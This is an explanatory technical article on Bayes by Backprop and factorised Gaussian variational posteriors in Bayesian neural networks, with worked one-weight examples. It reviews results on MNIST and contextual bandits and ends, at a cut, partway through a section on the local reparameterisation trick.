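# Bayes by Backprop and the limits of factorised Gaussian posteriors in Bayesian neural networks

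## Bayesian neural networks and the uncertainty they are meant to express

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Its prediction is an average over many weight settings that fit the examples reasonably well, and the disagreement among their predictions indicates how uncertain the answer remains given the examples.

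Nobody can compute the posterior distribution over the weights exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and three colleagues published in 2015, trains the approximation by gradient descent, as ordinary networks are trained. In its usual form, every weight has its own Gaussian (a bell curve with a mean and a variance), independent of all the others. Researchers have since worked out much of what this severe simplification loses, but they still disagree about whether the loss matters in deep networks.

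### A model with one weight

The smallest model with all the necessary parts is a straight line through the origin, y = wx plus noise, with one input x and one weight w. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the data D are two points, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2.

The prior, p(w), is the distribution over w before any data arrive, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability density of the observed outputs if w were the true weight. Here it is a product of two Gaussians, one centred on w and the other on 2w. In *Bayesian Neural Networks*, Goan and Fookes (2020) set up regression for a full network in the same way, with the network's output in place of wx. Maximising this likelihood minimises the squared error.

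The posterior, p(w | D), is the distribution over w given the prior and the data. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

The denominator, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w and only makes the posterior integrate to 1. A Gaussian prior times this Gaussian likelihood is Gaussian in w, so the posterior is also Gaussian, with variance 1/(1 + Σx²) = 1/6 and mean Σxy/(1 + Σx²) = 9/6 = 1.5. Least squares would give 9/5 = 1.8; the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

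To predict y at a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior density:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

This is the posterior predictive. In the example it is a Gaussian with mean 1.5x and variance 1 + x²/6.

### Noise, weight uncertainty and distance from the data

The two terms in that variance have different origins. The 1 is observation noise, and it would remain even if someone revealed the true w. The x²/6 comes entirely from not knowing w. A similar split holds for networks. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, writes it, for a correctly specified model, as

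Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var(f(x; w)),

where f(x; w) is the output of the network with weights w, and the outer expectation and variance run over the posterior. The literature calls the noise term aleatoric and the weight term epistemic. "Predictive variance" here always means the weight term alone, without the noise.

Predictive variance ought to grow away from the data because weight settings that give similar predictions near the observations can give different ones elsewhere. One posterior standard deviation either side of the mean covers slopes from about 1.1 to 1.9. Lines with those two slopes lie 0.8 apart at x = 1 and 4.9 apart at x = 6. The noise is the same at both points, but the predictive variance rises from 0.17 to 6. An ordinary network has one value per weight, so it extends a single curve into regions without data, with no corresponding increase in variance. Some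 classifiers do worse. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that the confidence of networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, a), becomes arbitrarily high as an input is scaled up.

But the growth depends on the model as well as the data. At x = 0 the predictive variance is zero, even though neither observation is there, because every line in the model passes through the origin. A linear model's predictive variance also cannot be higher in a gap between two clusters of points than at both clusters. A neural network's can, and much of the dispute over independent Gaussians is about whether the approximate posterior keeps that ability.

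Distance from the training data matters most under data shift, when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. The standard test case is a network trained on clean photographs and given blurred or noisy ones. Arbel and colleagues expect a Bayesian network to become less certain as images become more corrupted, though no theorem guarantees this. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had already pointed out that even exact averaging over the posterior does not guarantee robustness to shift when the model itself is wrong.

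More data removes weight uncertainty only if the data are informative about the weights, although many texts define weight uncertainty as the part that disappears with more data. In the one-weight model, the predictive variance at x = 6 is 36 before any observations. A thousand observations at x = 0 leave it at 36, because the output there is pure noise whatever w is. One observation at x = 6 reduces it to 36/37, or about 0.97. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this point. In his construction, a hidden coin flip decides the labels in one region, but all the training data come from a second region where the labels do not depend on the coin. The uncertainty stays at log 2 (one bit) for any number of training examples, and a single label from the first region removes it.

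### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The obstacle is the evidence, p(D), which is an integral over all the weights. With one weight, a sum over a hundred grid points would approximate it. Modern image classifiers have millions of weights, but even a network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights and biases, so a grid with only ten values for each would need 10¹⁵¹ terms.

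The calculation cannot be done algebraically either. The one-weight example worked because the output is linear in w, which makes the likelihood Gaussian in w. In a network, the first-layer weights pass through a non-linear function and then multiply the second-layer weights, so the likelihood is no longer Gaussian in the weights, and its product with a Gaussian prior has no standard form. The integral for the posterior predictive has no algebraic solution for the same reason.

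The numerator of Bayes' rule, p(D | w) p(w), and its gradient are easy to compute for any particular setting of the weights by running the network over the data. Practical methods use this fact. Some draw samples using only the numerator, while Bayes by Backprop maximises a lower bound on log p(D), the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which avoids the integral for p(D).

### Weights and the functions they produce

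Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, so a distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. Many different weight settings define the same function. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 50 hidden units has 50! orderings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴, and the posterior contains a copy of every solution for each ordering. With ReLU units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every output unchanged.

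Rügamer considers an extreme case in which the posterior has shrunk to equal point masses on all the reorderings of one weight vector. The weights still vary, often a great deal, but every setting gives the same output, so the predictive variance is exactly zero. If the network has more hidden units than the true function requires, several units can split the contribution of one in any proportion, and the posterior over weights does not shrink to isolated points even with unlimited data. Rügamer takes this leftover spread to be a kind of epistemic uncertainty that measures based on predictions miss. That may be a fair point about what the term should mean, but it makes no difference to any prediction.

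Most of the literature therefore judges an approximation by the distribution over functions it produces. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, observe that for nearly all tasks the distribution over weights matters only through its effect on the distribution over predictions. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) take the same view in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*. An independent Gaussian for each weight looks nothing like the posterior over weights, but on this view that is a problem only if it makes the predictions wrong. This makes the approximation harder to criticise. It also makes it harder to analyse, because the simplification is applied to the weights but affects the predictions only through a non-linear network.

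### Three yardsticks

To judge whether the predictions come out wrong, one needs something to compare them with. Three references recur.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape whose low ground is where the posterior density is high. For each sample, the particle gets a random push and follows the gradient for many small steps, and then an accept-or-reject test corrects for the error of taking finite steps. If the simulation runs for long enough, the resulting positions are samples from the exact posterior, whatever its shape. This takes a great deal of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took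 70,248 gradient steps over the full training set, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

Even that run may not have reached the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared three independent chains and found that for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the variation between chains was little more than the variation within them. For some individual weights, however, the chains clearly sampled different regions. Sharma and colleagues then reanalysed the published samples under data shift. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary test images but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. Resampling within one chain gave agreement above 94% throughout, so the small number of samples does not explain the gap. HMC is still the best available reference, close to exact on small regression problems but less reliable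 for image networks on shifted data. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that newer samplers need about as much computation as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point, but they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in large networks.

The infinite-width limit avoids sampling. As the hidden layers widen, the output becomes a sum of many small contributions. Radford Neal used a central-limit argument, published in 1996, to show that the prior over functions then approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior also approaches a Gaussian process, which matrix algebra gives exactly. The argument requires each weight's prior variance to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. Without that scaling, the prior can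 be absurd. Foong and colleagues calculate that a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a variance of 1 on every weight has an output standard deviation of roughly 1,000 at the origin before it has seen any data. With sensible scaling, they found HMC on a network of 50 hidden units almost indistinguishable from the infinite-width answer on a small regression problem, which is good evidence that both are reliable references. The limit is less useful for large datasets, where the matrix algebra requires a lot of computation, and Arbel and colleagues note that convolutional networks of ordinary width can outperform their infinite counterparts.

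Deep ensembles provide a different kind of comparison. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks on the same data, five by default, each with its own random initialisation and order of examples, and average their predictions. They proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian networks, but ensembles still resemble them. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) explains that an ensemble's prediction is the posterior predictive integral with the posterior replaced by point masses at the trained weight settings.

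*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) relates the methods through the problem of finding the distribution over weights that minimises the average loss plus a penalty for straying from the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the penalty is the KL divergence (a measure, in nats, of how far one distribution is from another), the unrestricted solution is the exact posterior. Variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop restrict the search to simple distributions. Ordinary deep ensembles have no strictly convex objective of this kind, so they have no unique distribution to approach. Young adds that, in his analysis, when the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement among them comes from noise in their random starts, at a scale fixed by a training setting. An ensemble is therefore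 a demanding benchmark for useful predictions but weak evidence about what the exact posterior looks like.

### Two questions for any approximation

For a method that replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, Foong and colleagues ask whether the family of distributions it allows contains a good approximation, and whether the method selects a good one from that family. Here "good" refers to the approximation's predictions, for the reasons above.

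In the one-weight model, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and variance 1/6, so the Gaussian family contains it, and minimising the KL divergence from it finds it. For a network with an independent Gaussian on each weight, it is not obvious that any member of the family gives the right predictions, or that training would find such a member. The remedy depends on which of these fails. If no member gives the right predictions, a better optimiser or a different prior cannot help, and we need a richer family. If a suitable member exists but training settles on another, the problem is in the objective or its optimisation, and a richer family may have the same problem.

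## The variational objective and the Bayes by Backprop algorithm

Bayes by Backprop looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of simple distributions over the weights. Write q(w | θ) for one member of the family, where θ is the list of numbers that specifies it. In the usual case, θ holds a mean and a spread for every weight. To measure closeness, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use the KL divergence from q to the posterior:

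KL(q ‖ posterior) = E_q[log q(w | θ) − log p(w | D)].

E_q means an average over weights drawn from q. The objective uses KL(q ‖ posterior) partly for convenience, because drawing from q takes only one random number per weight. The opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), is an average over the posterior, and HMC needs a lot of computation to sample from the posterior.

### The free energy

That formula still contains the intractable posterior. Bayes' theorem gives log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D). Substituting this, and taking log p(D) out of the average because it does not depend on w, gives

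KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D).

The evidence p(D) is the same for every q, so the θ that minimises the left-hand side also minimises

F(D, θ) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | w)].

The variational free energy is the sum of KL(q ‖ prior), which Blundell and colleagues call the complexity cost, and −E_q[log p(D | w)], which they call the likelihood cost. It involves only the prior, the likelihood and q. If training minimised the likelihood cost alone, q would shrink to a point mass at the weights that fit the data best. If it minimised the complexity cost alone, q would equal the prior whatever the data.

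A KL divergence is never negative, so F is at least −log p(D), with equality only when q is the posterior. The ELBO is −F, and it falls below log p(D) by exactly KL(q ‖ posterior). Comparing F for two candidates for q therefore shows which has the smaller divergence from the posterior, but not how large that divergence is, because log p(D) is unknown.

For a Gaussian q and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the complexity cost has a simple form. Each weight, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, contributes

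log(s/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s²) − 1/2.

The μ² term is ordinary weight decay on the means, as Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) point out in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*. The log(s/σ) term penalises precision, growing as q becomes narrower relative to the prior.

### The cost as the length of a message

Hinton and van Camp derived this cost function from a data compression problem long before Bayes by Backprop, in their 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its error on each example. The receiver runs the network and adds the errors to recover the outputs exactly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total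 message. A network that memorises its training set has small errors, but its weights need so much detail that the message is long.

If the sender and receiver agree to code the errors with a Gaussian distribution, the length of the coded errors is the squared error plus constants. Coding the weights the same way, to a fixed fine precision, gives weight decay. Hinton and van Camp thought this wasteful because it codes every weight to the same precision, including weights that could be less precise without hurting the network's performance.

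Their alternative gives each weight a Gaussian distribution Q. The sender uses a stream of random bits to pick a value w from Q, to within a tiny tolerance t, and transmits w using the agreed prior P. This takes −log t − log P(w) nats, which is large because t is tiny. Once the receiver has the weights and the errors, it can reconstruct the correct outputs, run the sender's learning algorithm and arrive at the same Q. Knowing both Q and w, it can then work out which random bits the sender used. The message has therefore also conveyed those bits, which amount to −log t − log Q(w) nats, so the sender can subtract them from its length. The tolerance cancels, and the average net length is E_Q[log Q(w) − log P(w)], which is the KL divergence from Q to P. A weight whose Q equals the prior adds nothing to the net length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*,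 trace this "bits-back" argument to Wallace in 1990.

The length of the message is therefore the free energy, which is KL(q ‖ prior) for the weights plus the expected misfit for the data. The compression view adds no new mathematics, but it explains why adding noise to the weights should reduce overfitting.

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected squared error exactly only for networks with a single non-linear hidden layer and linear outputs. With Gaussian weights, the total input to a hidden unit is also Gaussian, and they looked up the mean and variance of the unit's output in a precomputed table. They tried the method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, with 105 training examples and 521 weights. Of five runs, the network with the lowest objective value had a test error 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The ratio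 was 0.967 for the same network with no penalty on the weights and 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay.

They also reported two problems. When they used the full KL term from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and left the output bias to predict the average answer. They avoided this by multiplying the KL term by 0.05 at first and raising the factor to 1 in steps. Yet the useless solution had the lowest total cost of any they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding weights. This is an early example of the KL term outweighing the data. The other problem was that they gave every weight its own independent Gaussian for convenience, and they wrote that it was not clear how much this lost. They hoped training would push the noise in different weights towards independence, since the cost function penalises correlated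 noise too heavily.

### Sampling instead of integrating

Eighteen years later, few people used the method. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), attributed this to the integrals, whose analytical solutions are laborious to derive for small networks and unavailable for larger ones. He kept the independent Gaussians but estimated the expected loss by drawing weights from q and running the network, an approach that works for almost any network that backpropagation can train.

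The gradient with respect to a mean is then the average of the ordinary backpropagation gradient over the sampled weights. The gradient with respect to a variance is half the average second derivative of the loss, which is harder to compute. Graves replaced the second derivative with the square of the first, an approximation that is exact only when the network models the data perfectly.

The one-weight model y = wx, now with a single observation, y = 2 at x = 1, shows the resulting error. The negative log-likelihood is (2 − w)²/2 plus a constant, and its second derivative is 1 for every w. The squared first derivative, (w − 2)², averages 1.5 over the exact posterior. Graves's gradients vanish at the correct mean, 1, but at a variance of √2 − 1, about 0.41, instead of the posterior variance of 0.5.

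The method was nevertheless useful. On TIMIT, a standard speech dataset, Graves trained a recurrent network with 139,536 weights to recognise phonemes. Its error rate was 23.8% with learned means and variances, 25.4% with fixed-size weight noise and 27.1% with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. For predictions, he suggested using the mean of each weight, which he found worked well. This is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but it ignores the uncertainty in the weights.

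### The gradient of an average

Blundell and colleagues made the gradient estimates unbiased, so that they average to the true gradient, and allowed non-Gaussian priors.

The free energy is the average of a single quantity,

f(w, θ) = log q(w | θ) − log p(w) − log p(D | w),

over weights drawn from q(w | θ). The difficulty in differentiating it is that θ appears in f and also decides which weights come up. Averaging ∂f/∂θ while treating the sampled weights as constants misses this. For the mean of a Gaussian, that average is exactly zero, so the mean would never move.

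The solution is to draw the randomness from a distribution that does not contain θ. Let ε be noise with a fixed density q(ε), and let w = t(θ, ε), where t is a deterministic function that turns the noise into a sample from q(w | θ). Proposition 1 of the 2015 paper then states:

∂/∂θ E_q(w|θ)[f(w, θ)] = E_q(ε)[ (∂f/∂w)(∂w/∂θ) + ∂f/∂θ ].

To prove this, we write the average as an integral over w and change the variable to ε. The density in the integral is then q(ε), which does not depend on θ, so the derivative can move inside the integral and act only on f. The chain rule gives one term for the dependence of f on θ through w and one for its direct dependence on θ.

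The right-hand side is an average of ordinary gradients, so a single draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate requires no second derivatives. It also doesn't require a formula for KL(q ‖ prior), since evaluating log q and log p(w) at the sampled weights is enough.

### The seven steps

For a factorised Gaussian, a sampled weight is w = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent could make σ negative if it updated σ directly, so Blundell and colleagues instead optimise an unconstrained parameter ρ and compute σ = log(1 + exp ρ), which is always positive. When ρ is very negative, σ is close to exp ρ, and when ρ is large and positive, σ is close to ρ. The derivative of σ with respect to ρ is 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)).

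One training step, with learning rate α, is then:

1. Draw ε, one independent standard Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Set w = μ + log(1 + exp ρ) · ε, weight by weight.
3. Let θ = (μ, ρ).
4. Compute f(w, θ) = log q(w | θ) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
5. Compute the gradient for the mean, Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ.
6. Compute the gradient for the spread, Δρ = (∂f/∂w) · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
7. Replace μ with μ − αΔμ and ρ with ρ − αΔρ.

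The part of ∂f/∂w that takes the most computation is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which backpropagation computes for an ordinary network with weights w. Both updates use this same gradient. The network has twice as many parameters to train, and Blundell and colleagues found that each iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training.

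### One update by hand

The one-weight model with y = 2 at x = 1 shows what these steps do. Start at μ = 0 and ρ = 0, so that σ = log 2 = 0.693. Up to a constant,

f = −log σ − (w − μ)²/(2σ²) + w²/2 + (2 − w)²/2.

Suppose the draw is ε = 1, so w = 0.693. The derivative ∂f/∂w is −2.056, the sum of −1.443 from log q, 0.693 from the prior and −1.307 from the likelihood. The direct derivative ∂f/∂μ is +1.443, so Δμ = −0.614. The two contributions from log q always cancel in Δμ. For Δρ, ∂f/∂w is multiplied by ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)), which is 0.5, and the direct derivative ∂f/∂ρ is zero because w lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so Δρ = −1.028.

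If the draw is ε = −1 instead, w = −0.693 and the same arithmetic gives Δμ = −3.386 and Δρ = +0.972.

| | ε = 1 | ε = −1 | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δμ | −0.614 | −3.386 | −2 |
| Δρ | −1.028 | +0.972 | −0.028 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the exact gradient would move the mean to 0.2. The draw of 1 moves it to 0.061 and the draw of −1 moves it to 0.339, so both steps go in the right direction but differ greatly in size. For ρ, the exact gradient is almost zero and the two draws give gradients of opposite sign, so a single step is nearly all noise. The estimates are correct on average, but training a network with a million weights requires ways to reduce this noise.

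This example also has an exact solution. Averaging f over ε gives F = −log σ + σ² + μ² − 2μ plus a constant. Its derivatives, 2μ − 2 and 2σ − 1/σ, are zero at μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5. The exact posterior has the same mean and variance, because it is Gaussian and a single weight has no other weight to be correlated with. Any larger network has more than one weight, and its posterior may also not be Gaussian.

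The free energy falls from 3.27 nats at the start to 2.27 at the optimum, where it equals −log p(D). The likelihood cost drops from 3.16 to 1.67, while the complexity cost rises from 0.11 to 0.60. In Hinton and van Camp's terms, using about half a nat more to describe the weight shortens the description of the data by about one and a half nats.

### Dividing the KL term among minibatches

Networks train on minibatches, small random portions of the data. The free energy contains one likelihood term for every example but only one KL term for the whole dataset, so each of M minibatches should carry only part of the KL term. Graves gave each batch 1/M of it because, in his compression argument, the sender transmits the weights only once, however many batches the data come in. Omitting this factor is a serious mistake, because with 50,000 training images in batches of 128 it would count the KL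 term 391 times in each pass through the data.

The shares of the KL term need not be equal, as long as they add up to 1 over a pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues gave minibatch i of M the share 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1), so the first batch carries about half of the KL term, the second a quarter, and the first ten together 99.9%. They reasoned that the prior should matter most before the data have had much effect. With 391 batches, however, the prior term then has almost no effect on the other 381 updates. They reported that the scheme worked well, but two years later Fortunato and colleagues, including Blundell, went back to equal shares for recurrent networks.

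### The choice of prior

The prior that Blundell and colleagues recommend gives each weight a mixture of two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = π N(0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(0, σ₂²), with σ₁ larger than σ₂.

"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" tests a prior that mixes two zero-mean Gaussians, with σ₁ between 0.14 and 1 and σ₂ between 0.0003 and 0.0025. The narrow component concentrates most weights near zero, and the wide one allows a few large weights without a large penalty. Under a single Gaussian with standard deviation 0.0025, a weight of 1 has a negative log density of about 80,000 nats. Adding a wide component with σ₁ = 1 and π = 1/2 reduces this to about 2 nats.

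The KL divergence between a Gaussian and such a mixture has no simple formula. Hinton and van Camp had also used a mixture prior, and had to work with an upper bound on the divergence. Bayes by Backprop instead evaluates log q(w) − log p(w) at the sampled weights. When a formula does exist, as with a Gaussian prior, Blundell and colleagues found that sampling performed no better or worse than using the formula.

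Blundell and colleagues also tried learning π, σ₁ and σ₂ by minimising the free energy over them, but got worse results. They explain that the prior adapts much faster than q because it has a handful of parameters, while q has millions. Early in training, the prior moves to fit the poor initial weights. The KL term then penalises any departure from those weights, and training slows down or gets stuck. They instead chose the prior's parameters with a validation set and kept them constant.

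The explanation is plausible, but they give no figures for it, and the earlier evidence is mixed. When Graves learned the prior for networks with single-valued weights, it became far too narrow, and the phoneme error rose from 27.4% to 35.1% with a Gaussian prior. But he got his best result, an error of 23.8%, when he learned the prior together with a Gaussian q, using a formula for the best prior variance after each update. Hinton and van Camp also adapted their mixture prior during training. So the failure may depend on how one updates the prior, and perhaps on the size of the network.

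### The results of 2015

Blundell and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. They trained networks with two hidden layers and compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), dropout, and Bayes by Backprop with each prior. These are the percentages of test images that the networks misclassified:

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
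|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With the mixture prior, the method is about as good as dropout. At 1,200 units the difference is four images out of 10,000, much less than the sampling error of such a test, so the paper is right to call the results "comparable". With the Gaussian prior, the method is no better than SGD without regularisation, and it gets worse as the network grows. The benefit therefore depends on the prior at least as much as on having a distribution over the weights. The search for a good mixture covered 27 combinations of its parameters. The table also doesn't measure uncertainty, and a network can classify digits well while its predictive variance is badly wrong.

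The learned spreads did help identify weights that could be removed. Blundell and colleagues computed the signal-to-noise ratio |μ|/σ for each weight and set the weights with the lowest ratios to zero. In a network with two layers of 1,200 units, removing 75% of its 2.4 million weights left the test error at 1.24%. (They took this network from the end of training, so its error differs from the one in the table.) Removing 95% raised the error to 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%. Graves had used the same criterion. Blundell and colleagues write that he pruned at most 11% of the weights, but this looks like a slip, because 11.5% is the share left after the heaviest pruning in his results. Removing about 78% of the weights raised his error only from 23.8% to 24.0%.

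Blundell and colleagues tested uncertainty most directly in a regression on one input. They generated points from a wavy curve with a little noise and fitted an ordinary network and a Bayes by Backprop network to them. Where there were no data, the ordinary network's predicted variance shrank to zero and it gave a single extrapolation, while the Bayes by Backprop network's intervals widened. Intervals should widen away from the data, but this one example has no HMC run or other reference for comparison, so it cannot show whether they have the right width.

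### Mushrooms, and a claim about exploration

The last experiment in the 2015 paper used uncertainty to make decisions. In a contextual bandit, an agent repeatedly sees a description of a situation, picks an action and observes the reward for that action only, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior. Thompson sampling draws one set of weights from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under those weights. The choices vary while the posterior is wide and become more consistent as it narrows.

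In each situation, the agent received a description of a mushroom and chose whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −35 or 5 with equal probability (an average of −15), and not eating gave 0. Blundell and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with always acting correctly. An agent that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. Another, which acted at random 5% of the time, kept accumulating regret. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both actions from the beginning, and its regret soon almost stopped growing.

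Variational methods have a reputation for underestimating uncertainty, which in a bandit would mean exploring too little and settling on an action too early. Blundell and colleagues mention this problem but say they "did not find this in practice". Their evidence is one task with two actions, with results averaged over five runs.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, provided a much broader test. They ran Thompson sampling with many kinds of approximate posterior on eight bandits built from real datasets, with 50 runs each, and on an artificial one, the wheel. They tested Bayes by Backprop with default settings and with two tuned sets. All three versions ranked in the bottom half, behind a plain network that always chose the action with the highest prediction. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, using each method's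 default settings:

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Wheel, δ = 0.5 | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 8.4 | 102.4 |
| Plain network, greedy | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 104.7 |
| Bayesian regression on the last layer | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 1.1 | 11.4 |

The last row is a network with ordinary weights whose final hidden layer feeds an exact Bayesian linear regression.

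Bayes by Backprop again beat the greedy network on the mushroom task, but not on most of the other tasks. In Statlog, which uses space shuttle data, one of the seven actions is correct about 80% of the time. The version of Bayes by Backprop tuned on the mushroom task had a regret of 25.3%, with no variation between runs. An agent that always chose that usually correct action would have a similar regret, so this version probably never tried the others for long.

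The wheel bandit tests exploration directly. Each situation is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Outside an inner circle of radius δ, one of four other actions gives about 50, depending on the quadrant. Inside the circle, those four give about 1, slightly less than the safe action. As δ approaches 1, the high-reward region becomes rare, and an agent must keep trying apparently bad actions to discover it. At δ = 0.95, Bayes by Backprop with default settings did slightly worse than random choice, which picks the right action one time in five, and hardly better than the greedy network. It explored too little, a failure that Blundell and colleagues had not seen.

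Underexploration alone does not show that the independent Gaussians are the cause. Riquelme and colleagues considered three possible causes: the general tendency of variational methods to underestimate uncertainty, the factorised approximation, and incomplete optimisation. To separate them, they replaced the network with a linear model, for which one can calculate both the exact posterior and the best factorised Gaussian. Bayes by Backprop improved with more training at each step, but it never matched the best factorised Gaussian. Training time made a much larger difference than the choice between the best factorised Gaussian and the exact posterior. In a simulated bandit with 20 actions, the best factorised Gaussian even had lower regret than the exact posterior.

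In linear models, the factorised Gaussian family was adequate for choosing actions, but training failed to reach its best member. This may also help reconcile the two papers, since Blundell and colleagues made 64 gradient updates after every mushroom, whereas Riquelme and colleagues' default, after an initial period of heavier training, was 100 updates for every 20 decisions, or five per decision. The diagnosis does not necessarily extend to deep networks, where nobody can calculate the best factorised Gaussian. Longer training is also not an easy remedy for a bandit, because Riquelme and colleagues judged that optimising to convergence at every step would take an unreasonable amount of computation.

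## Training weight distributions in large networks

Riquelme and colleagues found that Bayes by Backprop fell short of the best factorised Gaussian even in a linear model. Finding that Gaussian is harder still in deep networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They compared Bayes by Backprop with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients. The network reached 67.7% accuracy in 210 epochs (passes through the data) with Adam, and 64.6% after 800 epochs with Bayes by Backprop. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues could not get Bayes by Backprop to train successfully on two larger networks.

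In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of training weight distributions in large networks to the doubled number of parameters and the noise that sampling adds to every gradient. The result also depends on the initial width of the approximate posterior q. Some remedies reduce the gradient noise, while others change the update rule.

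### One weight sample for a whole minibatch

Bayes by Backprop usually draws one set of weights per training step and runs every example in the minibatch through it. An unlucky draw affects all the examples at once, so their errors do not cancel. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, calculated the effect on the estimated log-likelihood of the dataset. With N training examples and M examples in the minibatch, its variance is

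N² [ Var(Lᵢ)/M + ((M − 1)/M) Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) ],

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i at the sampled weights. Only the variance term shrinks as the minibatch grows. Suppose Var(Lᵢ) is 1 and Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) is 0.1. Leaving out the factor N², the total is 0.19 for 10 examples, 0.109 for 100 and 0.101 for 1,000. The last tenfold increase in computation achieves almost nothing.

Sampling separate weights for each example would make the covariance between examples zero. But a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each example would need a million random numbers, and the hardware could no longer process the minibatch with one matrix multiplication.

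The local reparameterisation trick avoids this by sampling the input to each unit instead of the weights. A unit's input is b = Σ aᵢwᵢ, where the aᵢ are the outputs of the previous layer. If each wᵢ has its own independent Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then b is Gaussian too, with

mean γ = Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance δ = Σ aᵢ²σᵢ².

One can therefore draw b = γ + √δ · ζ directly, with a fresh standard Gaussian ζ for each unit and each example. For a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.2, and weight standard deviations 0.1 and 0.3, γ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units then needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. Kingma and colleagues also showed that the gradient for σᵢ² is less noisy even with a single example, because one random number affects the unit's input instead of a thousand whose individual effects are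 hard to separate.

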